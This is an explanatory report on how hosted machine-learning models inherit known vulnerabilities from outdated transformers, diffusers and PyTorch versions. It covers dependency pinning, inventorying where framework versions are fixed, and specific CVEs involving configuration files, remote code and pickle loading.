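# Known vulnerabilities that hosted machine-learning models inherit from outdated framework versions

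## How a hosted model comes to share vulnerabilities with other models

A hosted machine-learning model runs on servers that a company, university or public body operates, and its users reach it over a network. The model needs a framework, the library that defines it and carries out its calculations. The most common setup combines PyTorch, which does the numerical work, with transformers, a Python library from the company Hugging Face that runs on top of PyTorch and defines several hundred kinds of model. Like all large programs, frameworks contain security flaws. Their maintainers fix the flaws in new versions, and public databases eventually describe each flaw and list the affected versions. If an operator stays on an old version, anyone can look up its flaws, and every model running on that version shares them.

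### Weights, model code and environment

Deploying a model means deploying its weights, its code and its software environment. The weights are the numbers that training produced, often many gigabytes of them, and they come with a small configuration file that records details such as the number of layers. The model code is the Python program that defines the layers and the arithmetic inside each one. The software environment is everything else installed with them, including Python itself, PyTorch, transformers and dozens of smaller packages.

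A hosted model's weights, configuration and code can come from different places. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, one function call downloads the weights and configuration from the Hub, the company's public site for sharing models. The transformers library then picks the matching model code, builds the model with random weights and replaces them with the trained ones. For most models, this code is part of transformers, so it is installed with the environment. Some models instead use custom code, which consists of Python files that are stored in the model's own repository and run when the model loads. An operator has to allow this explicitly by setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

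Framework vulnerabilities are in the software environment a model runs in, so unrelated models can share them. If a model that translates Finnish and a model that sorts X-ray images both run on transformers 4.36.2, both have every flaw in that version, even if different people trained them on different data. Retraining either model will not remove those flaws. Poisoned weights and malicious custom model code, by contrast, stay with the model whose files contain them.

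Many models share vulnerabilities because they use the same library. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which announced version 5 of the transformers library, reports more than 400 model architectures, more than 750,000 compatible sets of weights on the Hub and over 3 million installations a day.

### From a requirements file to an image

Python software comes in packages, each with a name and a version number. A dependency is a package that another piece of software needs. Operators often list the dependencies of a service in a requirements file, which pip, the standard Python installer, can read. For a small service it might look like this:

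```
fastapi
torch>=2.4,<3
transformers==5.2.0
```

All three packages are direct dependencies because the file names them. The first line allows any version of FastAPI, a package for building web services. The second allows versions of PyTorch (`torch`) from 2.4 up to, but not including, 3. The third is a pin, a requirement for one exact version. In *Repeatable Installs*, the Python Packaging Authority (PyPA), which maintains pip, uses "pin" only for the `==` operator.

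The three lines install more than three packages. According to PyPI Stats' *transformers*, release 5.4.0 of the library requires nine others, including numpy, tokenizers and safetensors, and those can have requirements of their own. Packages installed this way are called transitive dependencies. PyTorch is not one of the nine, so the example file has to name it.

Resolution is the step in which an installer chooses one version of every package so that all requirements hold at once. PyPA's *Dependency Resolution* explains that pip starts with the newest version the requirements allow, reads that version's own requirements, and continues down the dependency tree. When two choices conflict, pip goes back and tries an older version. Sometimes no combination works. In PyPA's hypothetical example, one package needs `package_water` 2.4.2 or later and another needs exactly 2.3.1, so pip stops with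 an error. A real conflict of this kind can keep a security fix out of an environment even when the operator wants it.

Because resolution prefers new versions, the example file can install different versions in January and in June. Only transformers is pinned, so FastAPI, PyTorch and the transitive packages may all change. To keep every version the same, an operator needs a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and transitive dependency. The simplest lock file is a requirements file that pins every package, which `pip freeze` can generate. In *PEP 751*, Cannon (2024) counted at least five well-known Python tools for creating lock files, but no common standard. He proposed a standard file, `pylock.toml`, that an installer can use without resolving dependencies. The Python community accepted the proposal in March 2025.

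Operators of many models usually build an image, a packaged software environment, and start servers for one or more models from it, rather than installing packages afresh on each server. Building the image fixes the version of every package in it, even where the requirements file gives only a range. The line `fastapi` permits next month's release, but no server will have that release until someone rebuilds the image. The requirements file alone therefore may not show which versions an image contains. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, can record them.

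### The chain beneath one model

Many services do not call transformers themselves. They use a serving framework, a program that keeps a model in memory and handles many requests efficiently. PyPI's *Transformers*, the library's page on the public index from which pip downloads packages, names vLLM, SGLang and TGI as programs of this type that take their model definitions from transformers. For a service built on vLLM the chain looks roughly like this:

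```
service that answers users' requests
└── vLLM (serving framework)
    ├── PyTorch
    └── transformers
        ├── tokenizers
        ├── safetensors
        ├── huggingface-hub
        ├── numpy
        └── five other required packages
```

Transformers is a direct dependency if the file lists it, as the example file does, and a transitive one if only another package requires it. If the file contains only the line `vllm`, transformers is still present on the server with whatever flaws its version has, but a text search of the file for "transformers" finds nothing. The service inherits flaws from every package in its dependency tree, and the tree adds places where a version can be set, including image definitions and the serving framework's own requirements.

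### Pinning the framework and pinning the model's files

People also speak of pinning a model, which usually means fixing the version of its files. The Hub stores each model as a repository with a history of changes, like source code. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loading functions take an argument named `revision`, which can be a branch, a tag or the identifier of a commit (a recorded state of the files). The default is the branch `main`, so an operator who leaves the argument out gets the latest files the repository's owner has put there.

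Pinning a model's revision to a commit fixes its weights, configuration and any custom code. Hugging Face recommends this for models with custom code, because that code could otherwise change between loads. Pinning does not affect the version of transformers, so a service can load the same model files for two years on a framework that nobody has updated. A service can also run a current framework while its model files change.

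*Silent Injection*, by Hinds and Kammel, examined 1,668 public code repositories that use transformers and rated 2 of them safe, 48 partly safe and 1,618 unsafe. These figures measure missing revision pins, which could let an attacker swap a model's files. They don't show how many of the repositories used an outdated framework.

### How a flaw becomes a known vulnerability

A flaw exists from the day a maintainer releases the code that contains it. It becomes a known vulnerability when someone reports it publicly, which is how the documentation of PyPI's *pip-audit*, a scanner for Python environments, defines the term. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides a vulnerability's history into introduction, discovery, fix and disclosure, and notes that disclosure can come before or after the fix.

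A flaw in the transformers library meant that a doctored configuration file in a model repository could make the library download and run an attacker's code as soon as someone loaded the model. Pluto Security, the firm that found the flaw, gives its history in *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection*. The vulnerable code first shipped in version 4.56.0, on 29 August 2025. The firm reported it on 23 February 2026 to huntr, a platform that collects vulnerability reports, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 nine days later, on 4 March. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a single bullet among routine changes, without an identifier or a severity.

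Huntr then reserved an identifier for the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, in March. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier publicly labels one known vulnerability so that different parties can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), only authorised organisations assign these identifiers and publish the corresponding records. The entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, dates from 24 May, 81 days after the fix.

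A scanner also needs an advisory, a database entry that lists which versions of a package a vulnerability affects and which version fixes it. OSV, a public database for open-source software, has one for this flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) gives the affected range as everything before 5.3.0 and the fixed version as 5.3.0. It also lists each affected release, including 4.36.2 and 4.57.6. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives the same range and links to a third entry, GHSA-29pf-2h5f-8g72, in GitHub's database. The CVE, PYSEC and GHSA numbers are aliases, identifiers that different databases use for a single vulnerability.

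Each finding a scanner reports is a match between one package version in one environment and one advisory's range of affected versions. The pip-audit documentation shows an environment where version 0.5 of the web package Flask produces two findings. One is fixed in version 0.12.3 and the other in 1.0, so clearing both requires at least 1.0.

Advisories can give different ranges of affected versions, and some may be wrong. Pluto Security, which found the vulnerability, says it affects transformers only from version 4.56.0, and only when the optional package `kernels` is also installed, whereas OSV and GitLab include every earlier version. If Pluto Security is right, a server with transformers 4.36.2 never contained the vulnerable code. A scanner that relies on either database will still flag that server, because it matches version numbers and does not examine the code.

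### How a clean pin goes bad

Suppose an operator pinned `transformers==5.2.0` in a dependency file in February 2026 and has not changed it since. That version already contained CVE-2026-4372, but a scan in March or April could not have found it because no advisory existed yet. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), dated 3 June, describes another flaw, which lets a model repository run code through the part of transformers that loads LightGlue models, and it names version 5.2.0. On 1 September, CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) disclosed a third flaw, CVE-2026-80047. The library saved Python files from a model's repository to the server's disk before checking whether the user trusted them.

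| Date in 2026 | Event | How many of the three flaws had a public entry covering 5.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Pluto Security reports the first flaw privately | 0 |
| 4 March | Hugging Face releases the fix in 5.3.0 | 0 |
| 24 May | CVE-2026-4372 becomes public | 1 |
| 3 June | GitLab lists CVE-2026-5241 | 2 |
| 1 September | CERT publishes CVE-2026-80047 | 3 |

The file and the server code are the same in every row, so a scan result means little without its date.

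Upgrading once would not have been enough either. An operator who moved to 5.3.0 in March escaped the first flaw, but 5.3.0 was within the range CERT gave for the September flaw, 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. At that point CERT knew of no patch. OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* gives a different range for the same flaw, 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, so a server on 5.12.1 is affected according to OSV but not according to CERT.

CVE-2026-4372 was disclosed nine months after release, which is quick. Liu and colleagues collected 890 vulnerabilities in packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects and found that the median time before disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months for Python packages in general. A version with no known vulnerabilities when someone pins it very probably contains flaws that will get CVE numbers years later.

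### Why people pin

Pinning is still reasonable. PyPA recommends it as protection against bugs and incompatibilities in new releases, and operators who use transformers have good reason to want that protection. Version 5.0.0, released in January 2026, was the library's first major release in five years. According to the release notes, which NewReleases' *pypi transformers 5.0.0* reproduces, it includes 1,200 changes made since the previous minor release. Some are backwards-incompatible, including changes to tokenization, the step that cuts text into the units a model reads. A service whose requirements file listed `transformers` without a version would have installed all of these changes at its next rebuild, even if its operators weren't ready for them.

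Upgrading a framework can change a model's outputs even when nothing visibly breaks. Operators who have tested a model, or had a regulator approve it, want the deployed system to behave like the one that passed, and researchers need others to be able to repeat their published results. Both therefore have a reason to keep the old version. Custom model code is another reason, because its author wrote it for the version of the transformers library current at the time and may never update it.

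New releases also bring new flaws. According to Pluto Security, a clean-up of existing code in version 4.56.0 introduced the code behind CVE-2026-4372, so operators who upgraded promptly in the autumn of 2025 acquired a vulnerability that those who had pinned 4.55.4 avoided.

PyPA's *install_requires vs requirements files* advises library developers to state version ranges rather than exact pins, because a library's pin stops everyone downstream from upgrading. A requirements file for a complete environment often pins everything so that the installation is repeatable. A hosted model runs in a complete environment, so pinning suits it as long as somebody keeps raising the pins, and new releases are frequent. Debian's *transformers* page listed 5.23.0 as the newest release on 20 November 2026, which put a service still on January's 5.0.0 twenty-three minor versions behind.

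## Finding every place where a framework version is fixed

Five things can pin a hosted model to a framework version: requirements files, requirements a tool recorded when the model was saved, prebuilt cloud images, a serving framework's version limits, and custom model code. Different people control these, and changing one may affect a single model or every model an organisation hosts. A text search misses transitive dependencies and the contents of images, so an inventory works better if it starts with the models in service and traces each one's version back to whatever pins it.

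### Reading the running version

The starting point is the hosting platform's list of endpoints, the network addresses at which models answer requests. An endpoint appears there even if everyone has forgotten the code that created it. For each endpoint, the inventory needs the framework version that the server has actually loaded. These lines print it, as long as they run in the server's own environment and with the same Python interpreter:

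```
import torch, transformers
print(transformers.__version__, transformers.__file__)
print(torch.__version__)
```

The `__file__` value shows where Python loaded the library from, which matters when a server holds more than one copy. `pip list` prints the other packages, but only for the environment it runs in, and one image can contain several environments. An operator who cannot open a session on the server can usually start the same image elsewhere and run the checks there. The results will be correct unless the server installs more packages at startup.

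When transformers saves a model, it writes its own version number into the model's configuration file, `config.json`, as `transformers_version`. This field records the version that saved the files, which may differ from the version running on the server. Loading the model does not install the recorded version, and a server with a different version will normally load the model anyway.

In one example, from the Hugging Face forum thread *How is transfomers_verion and pytorch_version determined*, a user had built a model with transformers 4.23.1 and wanted to deploy it on SageMaker, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The deployment code that the Hub suggested specified transformers 4.17.0, and the model ran with that version on at least one type of server. An inventory compiled from `config.json` files would probably have listed 4.23.1 for that server. The opposite error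 can also occur, because a model saved in 2023 keeps its old version number even on a server with a current framework.

### Requirements files

Many model repositories on the Hub include a `requirements.txt`. The transformers library does not read this file when it loads a model, so the versions in it take effect only if a person or a hosting platform installs them.

For demo applications, which Hugging Face hosts as "Spaces", the requirements file does determine what runs. According to Hugging Face's *Handling Spaces Dependencies in Gradio Spaces*, the platform builds an environment from the `requirements.txt` at the top of the application's repository. Packages to install beforehand, such as a newer pip, can be listed in `pre-requirements.txt`, and Debian Linux system packages in `packages.txt`. A line in `README.md` can set the version of Gradio, the library that draws the web page.

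The environment also contains packages that none of these files mention, including `huggingface_hub` and `datasets`. In the forum thread *Huggingface docker python packages*, a user asked for a list of them. The person who replied could not find one and instead printed the versions from inside a running environment.

The requirements file that Larnholt, in *excom-ai-demo / requirements.txt*, wrote for one such application shows how exact and loose requirements mix:

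```
vllm==0.6.4.post1
torch==2.5.1
transformers>=4.44
```

vLLM and PyTorch have exact pins, but transformers has only a lower bound, so its version depends on when the platform built the environment and on what vLLM requires. The repository's owner controls the file, which applies to only one application. But anyone can duplicate a Space, and the duplicate keeps the old file when the original's owner updates theirs.

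### Requirements recorded when someone saves a model

Some tools write the requirements themselves. MLflow, an open-source program for tracking training runs and packaging models, is a widely used example. According to MLflow's documentation, saving a model also produces three environment files in the model's folder:

- `requirements.txt` lists the Python packages.
- `python_env.yaml` gives the Python version and the build tools, and refers to `requirements.txt` for the rest.
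- `conda.yaml` describes the same environment for conda, an alternative installer.

MLflow infers the packages from the library the model uses, and installs them again when someone serves the model. A data scientist can therefore fix the framework version in production by saving a model, without typing a version number. Each saved model has its own package list, so an organisation has to check every saved model.

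The inferred list doesn't pin every dependency, as a lock file would. For a model built with scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, the documentation shows only three pins: `mlflow==2.9.2`, `scikit-learn==1.3.2` and `cloudpickle==3.0.0`. Scikit-learn also needs numpy and scipy, which the list omits, so their versions can change each time MLflow builds the environment.

Since version 2.16.0, MLflow can also record transitive dependencies if an operator sets `MLFLOW_LOCK_MODEL_DEPENDENCIES=true`. This requires uv, a separate package manager, and MLflow skips the step if uv is missing. MLflow resolves the dependencies again when it locks them, so the locked versions may differ from those in the training environment. A project that already has a uv lock file avoids this problem because MLflow copies the versions from that file.

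Anyone with write access to the saved model can change its requirements without retraining it. MLflow provides `mlflow.models.update_model_requirements()` for this, and its documentation advises against editing the files by hand. The change takes effect only at the next rebuild, so the inventory should record both the requirements list and the framework version that is running.

Commercial platforms use the same files. Databricks' *Log model dependencies* describes a hosting service that installs public packages from the saved `requirements.txt`. On Databricks, MLflow also records the Databricks runtime version in the model's metadata, for example `10.2.x-cpu-ml-scala2.12`. Like `transformers_version`, this entry does not show what a server runs today.

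### Prebuilt cloud images

Cloud companies publish images with PyTorch, transformers and the graphics-card software already installed. On SageMaker, an operator selects one by giving version numbers in Python code. The sample code in AWS's *How do I deploy a HuggingFace model on SageMaker AI?* contains `transformers_version="4.26"` and `pytorch_version="1.13"`. This `transformers_version` determines what runs because it selects the image, unlike the field of the same name in `config.json`.

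The image's name usually shows the result. Hugging Face's *Available DLCs on AWS* lists this one, among others:

```
huggingface-pytorch-inference:2.6.0-transformers4.51.3-gpu-py312-cu124-ubuntu22.04
```

It contains PyTorch 2.6.0, transformers 4.51.3, Python 3.12 and CUDA 12.4, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. AWS and Hugging Face decide which combinations of versions exist, and the operator picks one. That choice can apply to dozens of models if a team copies the same deployment code.

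AWS's *Prebuilt SageMaker image support policy* ends security patches for these images 365 days after release, or only 30 days after release for images built around TGI, Hugging Face's serving framework. Among images that include transformers, AWS supports only the one with the latest version. AWS's *Framework Support Policy* lists 28 October 2024 as the end of patches for PyTorch 1.13. Anyone who copies the how-to's sample code in December 2026 therefore starts a new service on an image that AWS stopped patching more than two years earlier.

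A patched image does not replace one that is already in use. AWS requires operators to delete the old image and fetch the new one. Similarly, Google Cloud's *Deep Learning Containers framework support policy* states that a published version never changes and that older versions may have vulnerabilities. For high-severity flaws, AWS recommends that customers build a patched image and store it in their own registry. The inventory then has to include that private image, whose name may not show any versions.

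Some official image names are also incomplete. TGI image names include PyTorch and TGI but not transformers. AWS names one image after SGLang 0.5.7, another serving framework. That image contains transformers 4.57.1, which is in the affected range of CVE-2026-4372, but users have to check AWS's package table to find the transformers version.

Even a complete image name can differ from the version that is running. According to Hugging Face's *sagemaker huggingface inference toolkit*, a model archive can include a `code/` folder with an `inference.py` script and a `requirements.txt` for additional packages. A reply in *How is transfomers_verion and pytorch_version determined* recommends a `requirements.txt` to users who need a transformers version that no image offers. The server then runs the version from that file, while the image name still shows the original. Adding the three lines above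 to `inference.py` writes the running versions to the endpoint's log.

### Limits set by a serving framework

vLLM's maintainers decide which versions of transformers and PyTorch it accepts, and the operator chooses only which vLLM version to install. That choice applies to every model the installation serves.

The package metadata of vLLM 0.21.0 requires transformers 4.56.0 or later, but excludes all releases from 5.0 to 5.4 and 5.5.0. The exclusions cover 5.3.0, which fixed CVE-2026-4372, so an operator who wants that fix with this version of vLLM has to install a transformers release later than 5.5.0. vLLM's *Previous Releases* states that the older 0.9 series requires transformers below 4.54.0, so it can't be installed with any release of transformers 5.

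Release notes are a poor substitute for the metadata. In the notes for version 0.20.0, vLLM made transformers 5 the supported baseline, which suggests that no later installation would have transformers 4. Yet the metadata of 0.21.0 still permits 4.57.6, and pip goes by the metadata. This command prints the limits of the installed version:

```
python -c "import importlib.metadata as m; print(m.requires('vllm'))"
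```

PyTorch can be harder to change than transformers. In the forum thread *Hard prereq on Torch 2.9.0*, a user with PyTorch 2.9.1 could not install a vLLM build that required exactly 2.9.0. The reply warned against bypassing the requirement, because parts of vLLM are compiled for one specific PyTorch version. The vLLM version then effectively fixes the PyTorch version too.

Add-ons can also restrict framework versions. The plugin that runs vLLM on Intel's Gaudi chips used to require transformers below 5, and vLLM's *release notes v0.19.1* record that its developers removed this requirement. On servers with an older plugin, upgrading vLLM alone would not have made transformers 5 installable.

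### Custom model code

Custom model code can restrict the framework version without naming one. Its Python files use classes and functions from transformers and break when a new release renames or removes them. Often nobody knows which versions work until a model fails to load.

An operator can identify these models by `trust_remote_code=True` in the serving code and, usually, by an `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. That entry links the library's loading functions to the repository's Python files. For these models, the `transformers_version` field is a useful clue to which version the author worked with. To find out whether a newer version works, the operator has to load the model with it in a separate environment and compare the outputs.

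The model's author controls the code, although an operator can edit a private copy. Only one model has the restriction, but if it shares an image with 20 others, all 21 stay on the old version until someone moves it to its own image. Separate images may be necessary anyway, since LMMs Engine's *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* lists some model families that need a Transformers version below 5 and one that needs at least 5.3.0.

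Where transformers 5 was not backward compatible, the models affected were usually those with custom code, according to vLLM's *Upgrade to Transformers v5* (2026), a public list of the problems that delayed vLLM's upgrade.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how common such code is on five platforms for sharing models. They counted a repository if it met any of three conditions:

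- It had the tag `custom_code`.
- It contained a file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`.
- It contained a Python file whose name began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`.

OpenMMLab has its own library for loading models, so they counted all of its repositories.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Share of the platform | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
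| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 1.7% | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 3.2% | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 4.6% | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 100% | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 100% | 16 |

The total is 46,097 repositories, about 1.9% of those on the five platforms. This is probably somewhat too high, because an `__init__.py` file can belong to a helper program that never runs when the model loads. The researchers traced which Python files could run during loading and found only 67,009 of 128,487. The total may also count some models twice, since Siddiq and colleagues attribute a burst of 3,863 new OpenCSG repositories in August 2024 to a feature for copying repositories from other platforms.

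An operator's own share could still be well above 2%, because operators don't choose models at random. The study's example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025, and 64.4% of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text. The researchers also read roughly 600 developer discussions of custom code and found repeated complaints that the installed library didn't match the version a model expected. They did not measure which transformers versions the repositories need, so the study cannot show how many of these models would block an upgrade.

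### A sample inventory

The inventory of a small, invented operator could look like this:

| Model | Where the version is fixed | What is written there | transformers version running | Who can change it | Models it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket classifier | SageMaker image, chosen in a notebook | `transformers_version="4.26"` | 4.26.0 | Support team | 6 |
| Chat assistant | Limits of vLLM 0.21.0 | 4.56.0 or later, with exclusions | 4.57.6 | Platform team, within vLLM's limits | 14 |
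| Contract checker | `requirements.txt` from MLflow | `transformers==4.36.2` | 4.36.2 | Legal data team | 1 |
| Protein search | Custom model code | Nothing; `config.json` gives 4.41.0 | 4.51.3 | The model's author | 1 |
| Summary demo | `requirements.txt` of a Space | `transformers>=4.44` | 5.2.0 | Unknown | 1 |

A full version would also have columns for PyTorch, the date someone checked the running version, and the image's digest, a checksum that identifies its exact contents. The digest matters because a publisher can reuse an image name for new contents. A model can also need several rows. For example, if the chat assistant had custom code, upgrading vLLM might still leave it on transformers 4.

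### How an inventory goes wrong

A recently built image can still contain old packages. Build tools such as Docker assemble an image in layers, one for each instruction, and reuse a stored layer when its instruction has not changed. If the instruction is `pip install transformers`, a rebuild in December can reuse the layer from January and keep January's version. Docker's `--no-cache` option makes it run every instruction again, and `--pull` makes it check for a newer base image. Reading the version from the finished image shows whether the rebuild updated the package.

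A search for requirements files will miss versions fixed in notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. In AWS's how-to, one notebook cell upgrades the SageMaker package and a later cell requests transformers 4.26. An endpoint deployed this way keeps running after its author closes the notebook, which may exist only in that person's account. The inventory therefore has to include a search of notebook files for `pip install` and `transformers_version`.

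Developers sometimes copy part of a library into their own project, often to change a few lines. The copy has no package entry, so `pip list` and scanners that read package names and versions miss it. Upgrading the installed package does not change the copy. One demo application on Hugging Face's Hub contains at least part of the transformers source, including its instructions for testing new SageMaker images. Searching the image for file names such as `modeling_utils.py` outside the normal package folder will find many of these copies.

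Finally, some models have no owner, because the person who deployed them changed jobs or the project ended. These models are easy to overlook because services that already use a framework version keep working after Google Cloud stops patching it. The platform's list of endpoints will include them, and its billing records and request logs can show who pays for them and whether anyone still uses them. If no one uses a model, shutting down its endpoint removes the vulnerabilities without an upgrade.

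## Which known vulnerabilities old transformers and PyTorch versions carry

To exploit most known vulnerabilities in old versions of transformers and PyTorch, an attacker has to prepare a file, such as a model's configuration, its weights or a saved training run. When a vulnerable server opens the file, the attacker's code runs with the server's permissions and can read whatever the server can, often including passwords for cloud services. For a smaller group of vulnerabilities, the attacker only has to send text to a model. Two servers with the same versions can therefore face very different risks, depending on who chooses the models they load.

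### Configuration files that run code

Two flaws made public in 2026 let a doctored `config.json` bypass `trust_remote_code=False`. Operators expect this default setting to let the library read data from a model's repository without running any Python files from it.

Pluto Security traced CVE-2026-4372 to the way transformers reads that file. The library copied every field onto an internal settings object, including fields meant only for the library's own use. One such field, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the step in which a model relates the parts of its input to each other. Since version 4.50.0, the library can also download attention code from the Hub, in packages called kernels, and run it. An attacker who set the private field could make the library download and run a kernel from the attacker's own repository. The download code did not check `trust_remote_code`.

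Hugging Face's developers had already guarded against part of this. The library overwrote the public version of the attention setting when it read a configuration, and removed the private field when it saved one. But it did not remove the private field on reading, so the field remained when the library loaded an attacker's file. Because the library removed the field on saving, it should not appear in any `config.json` from the Hub, and an operator can search stored configuration files for it to detect tampering.

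Transformers has been able to download kernels since March 2025, but the private field could not trigger a download until the clean-up in version 4.56.0 (pull request 40542). The attack needs the `kernels` package, which `transformers[all]` and `transformers[kernels]` install but a plain `pip install transformers` does not.

It is uncertain how many servers had the `kernels` package. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable transformers versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels`, less than 1% as many. The firm calls `kernels` a default in every setup that runs models on graphics cards. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, although downloads are a rough measure because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Running `pip show kernels` in a server's environment shows whether the package is installed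 there.

Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw in two places. The library now ignores this private field and a similar one when it reads a configuration. It also requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside `kernels-community`, Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, since a list of forbidden ones works only if developers foresee every dangerous field.

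CVE-2026-5241 concerns LightGlue, a model that finds matching points in two images, and does not involve `kernels`. When the library loads LightGlue, it also loads a second configuration nested inside the first. According to GitLab, the library took the `trust_remote_code` value for this nested step from the repository's `config.json` and ignored the operator's setting. The author of a malicious repository could therefore allow their own code to run.

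Version 4.53.0 introduced the vulnerable code along with LightGlue, and 5.5.0 fixes it, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241*. The published affected range includes all versions before 5.5.0. An operator who upgraded to 5.3.0 because of CVE-2026-4372 still has this flaw. Operators who have never used LightGlue can be exposed too, because the library reads the model type from `config.json`, and a repository presented as a language model can have LightGlue listed as its type there.

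Both attacks depend on someone loading a malicious repository, and people do download them. Pluto Security describes one that the security firm HiddenLayer found in May 2026, which contained a program that stole passwords and keys. It had reached the top of the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Users had to start the program by hand, so the download count does not show how many ran it. An attack using CVE-2026-4372 would only have required them to load the model.

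### Related flaws in diffusers

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had similar problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports on research by the security firm Zafran. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker could arrange for the loader to find code that the check had missed. Zafran's findings have three CVE numbers:

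- CVE-2026-44827: if the caller did not ask for custom code, a text-formatting error made the loader look for a Python file that the check did not cover.
- CVE-2026-45804: a repository's owner could change the configuration between two downloads, about 0.3 seconds apart. This worked only if the server had no stored copy of the model.
- CVE-2026-44513: three further variants had the same cause, and one of them skipped the check entirely for models loaded from a local copy.

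Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, fixes all of them by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its research on 27 July, so operators who had upgraded by then were safe. Diffusers is a separate package, so upgrading transformers does not upgrade it.

Zafran also disclosed a similar flaw in transformers and said Hugging Face had acknowledged it. Mascellino gives no CVE number or fixed version.

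### Files saved before the operator agrees

CVE-2026-80047 is a milder failure of the same safeguard. Affected versions saved `custom_generate/generate.py`, a file in which some model repositories include their own text-generation code, before checking whether the operator allowed custom code. If the operator did not, the file stayed on the disk but did not run.

The CERT Coordination Center first published the wrong range of affected versions. On 24 September 2026, it corrected the range to 4.57.0–5.16.1, which matches OSV. Version 5.17.0, released on 9 September, contains the fix.

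Hugging Face explains the corrected range in a statement attached to the revised note. The function responsible did not exist before version 4.52, and versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 required consent before saving the file. Versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6 saved it before checking for consent, so loading a model from a repository that contained the file was enough to save it. From 5.0.0, the caller has to request custom generation code explicitly.

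Hugging Face and CERT/CC disagree about what the saved file can do. CERT/CC warns that the library might later run it while loading a trusted model. Hugging Face replies that the file's path and module name include the 40-character identifier of the commit it came from, so files from different repositories, or from different revisions of one repository, cannot share a path. It has invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise. Hugging Face's argument is specific and anyone can check it in the code, so the likely harm is an unwanted file, unless someone produces a working example of the attack.

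Upgrading does not delete files that an older version saved. Deleting the folder `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` removes them, and the library rebuilds the folder when needed. The downloaded weights are in a different folder, so they stay in place.

A related flaw did let code run. Until June 2026, the transformers library treated any folder on the server's own disk as trusted and ran generation code from it without asking for permission. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* reproduces the change Hugging Face's developers made that month to end this behavior. Many operators download a model to a local folder before loading it, so a local folder can easily contain a stranger's code. The change's description mentions no CVE number, so scanners may not report the flaw.

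### Saved data that runs code when loaded

PyTorch has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and those instructions can call Python functions, so opening a file from an untrusted source can run malicious code. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and descriptions of them. For pickle files, PyTorch's loading function `torch.load` has a `weights_only=True` option that restricts a file to a short list of harmless object types. PyTorch made this the default in version 2.6.

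In April 2025, CVE-2025-32434 showed that a crafted file could run code even when `torch.load` was restricted with `weights_only=True`. The flaw affects PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, and version 2.6.0 fixes it. To exploit it, an attacker has to supply a file that the server opens with `torch.load`. Pluto Security compares the flaw to CVE-2026-4372 because both left operators vulnerable even when they had chosen the documented safe setting. It recommends treating any function that loads a model as one that can run code.

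CVE-2026-1839 is a flaw in transformers that is dangerous only with PyTorch versions before 2.6. The library's `Trainer` class runs training and regularly saves a checkpoint, a set of files from which an interrupted run can resume. One of these files, `rng_state.pth`, stores the random number generator's state. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839*, `Trainer` opened it with `torch.load` but left out `weights_only=True`. PyTorch 2.6 and later apply this protective setting by default. In older versions, a checkpoint from an attacker can run code when someone resumes training from it. The developers had put the call inside a safety function, `safe_globals()`, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Transformers package* notes that this function gives no protection in those versions.

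Safety, a company with its own database of Python vulnerabilities, lists every transformers version before 5.0.0rc3 as affected, so 5.0.0 is the first regular release with the fix. An operator who must stay on transformers 4 can instead move to PyTorch 2.6 or later, which also fixes CVE-2025-32434.

Upgrading transformers alone may leave an old PyTorch in place. Transformers 4.56.0 required PyTorch 2.2 or later, according to OverCtrl's *release notes*, and by May 2026 the minimum had risen only to 2.4, according to Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026). A server can therefore run transformers 5.9.0, which has the fix for `Trainer`, on PyTorch 2.5.1, which still has CVE-2025-32434.

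Servers not upgraded for several years have older flaws of this type. GitLab lists four from 2024. One is in `load_repo_checkpoint()`, a function for models built with TensorFlow, an alternative to PyTorch. The function opened pickle files from potentially untrustworthy sources. PyUp, a service that checks Python dependencies, lists every transformers version before 4.38.0 as affected, including 4.36.2, which often appears in old requirements files. The other three flaws involve files for the Trax, MaskFormer and MobileViTV2 models.

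### Conversion scripts

Researchers often publish a new model in the format of their own training software. The transformers source code includes scripts that convert these models to the transformers format. An engineer usually runs one of these scripts once per model, and a server that answers users' requests does not need to run them.

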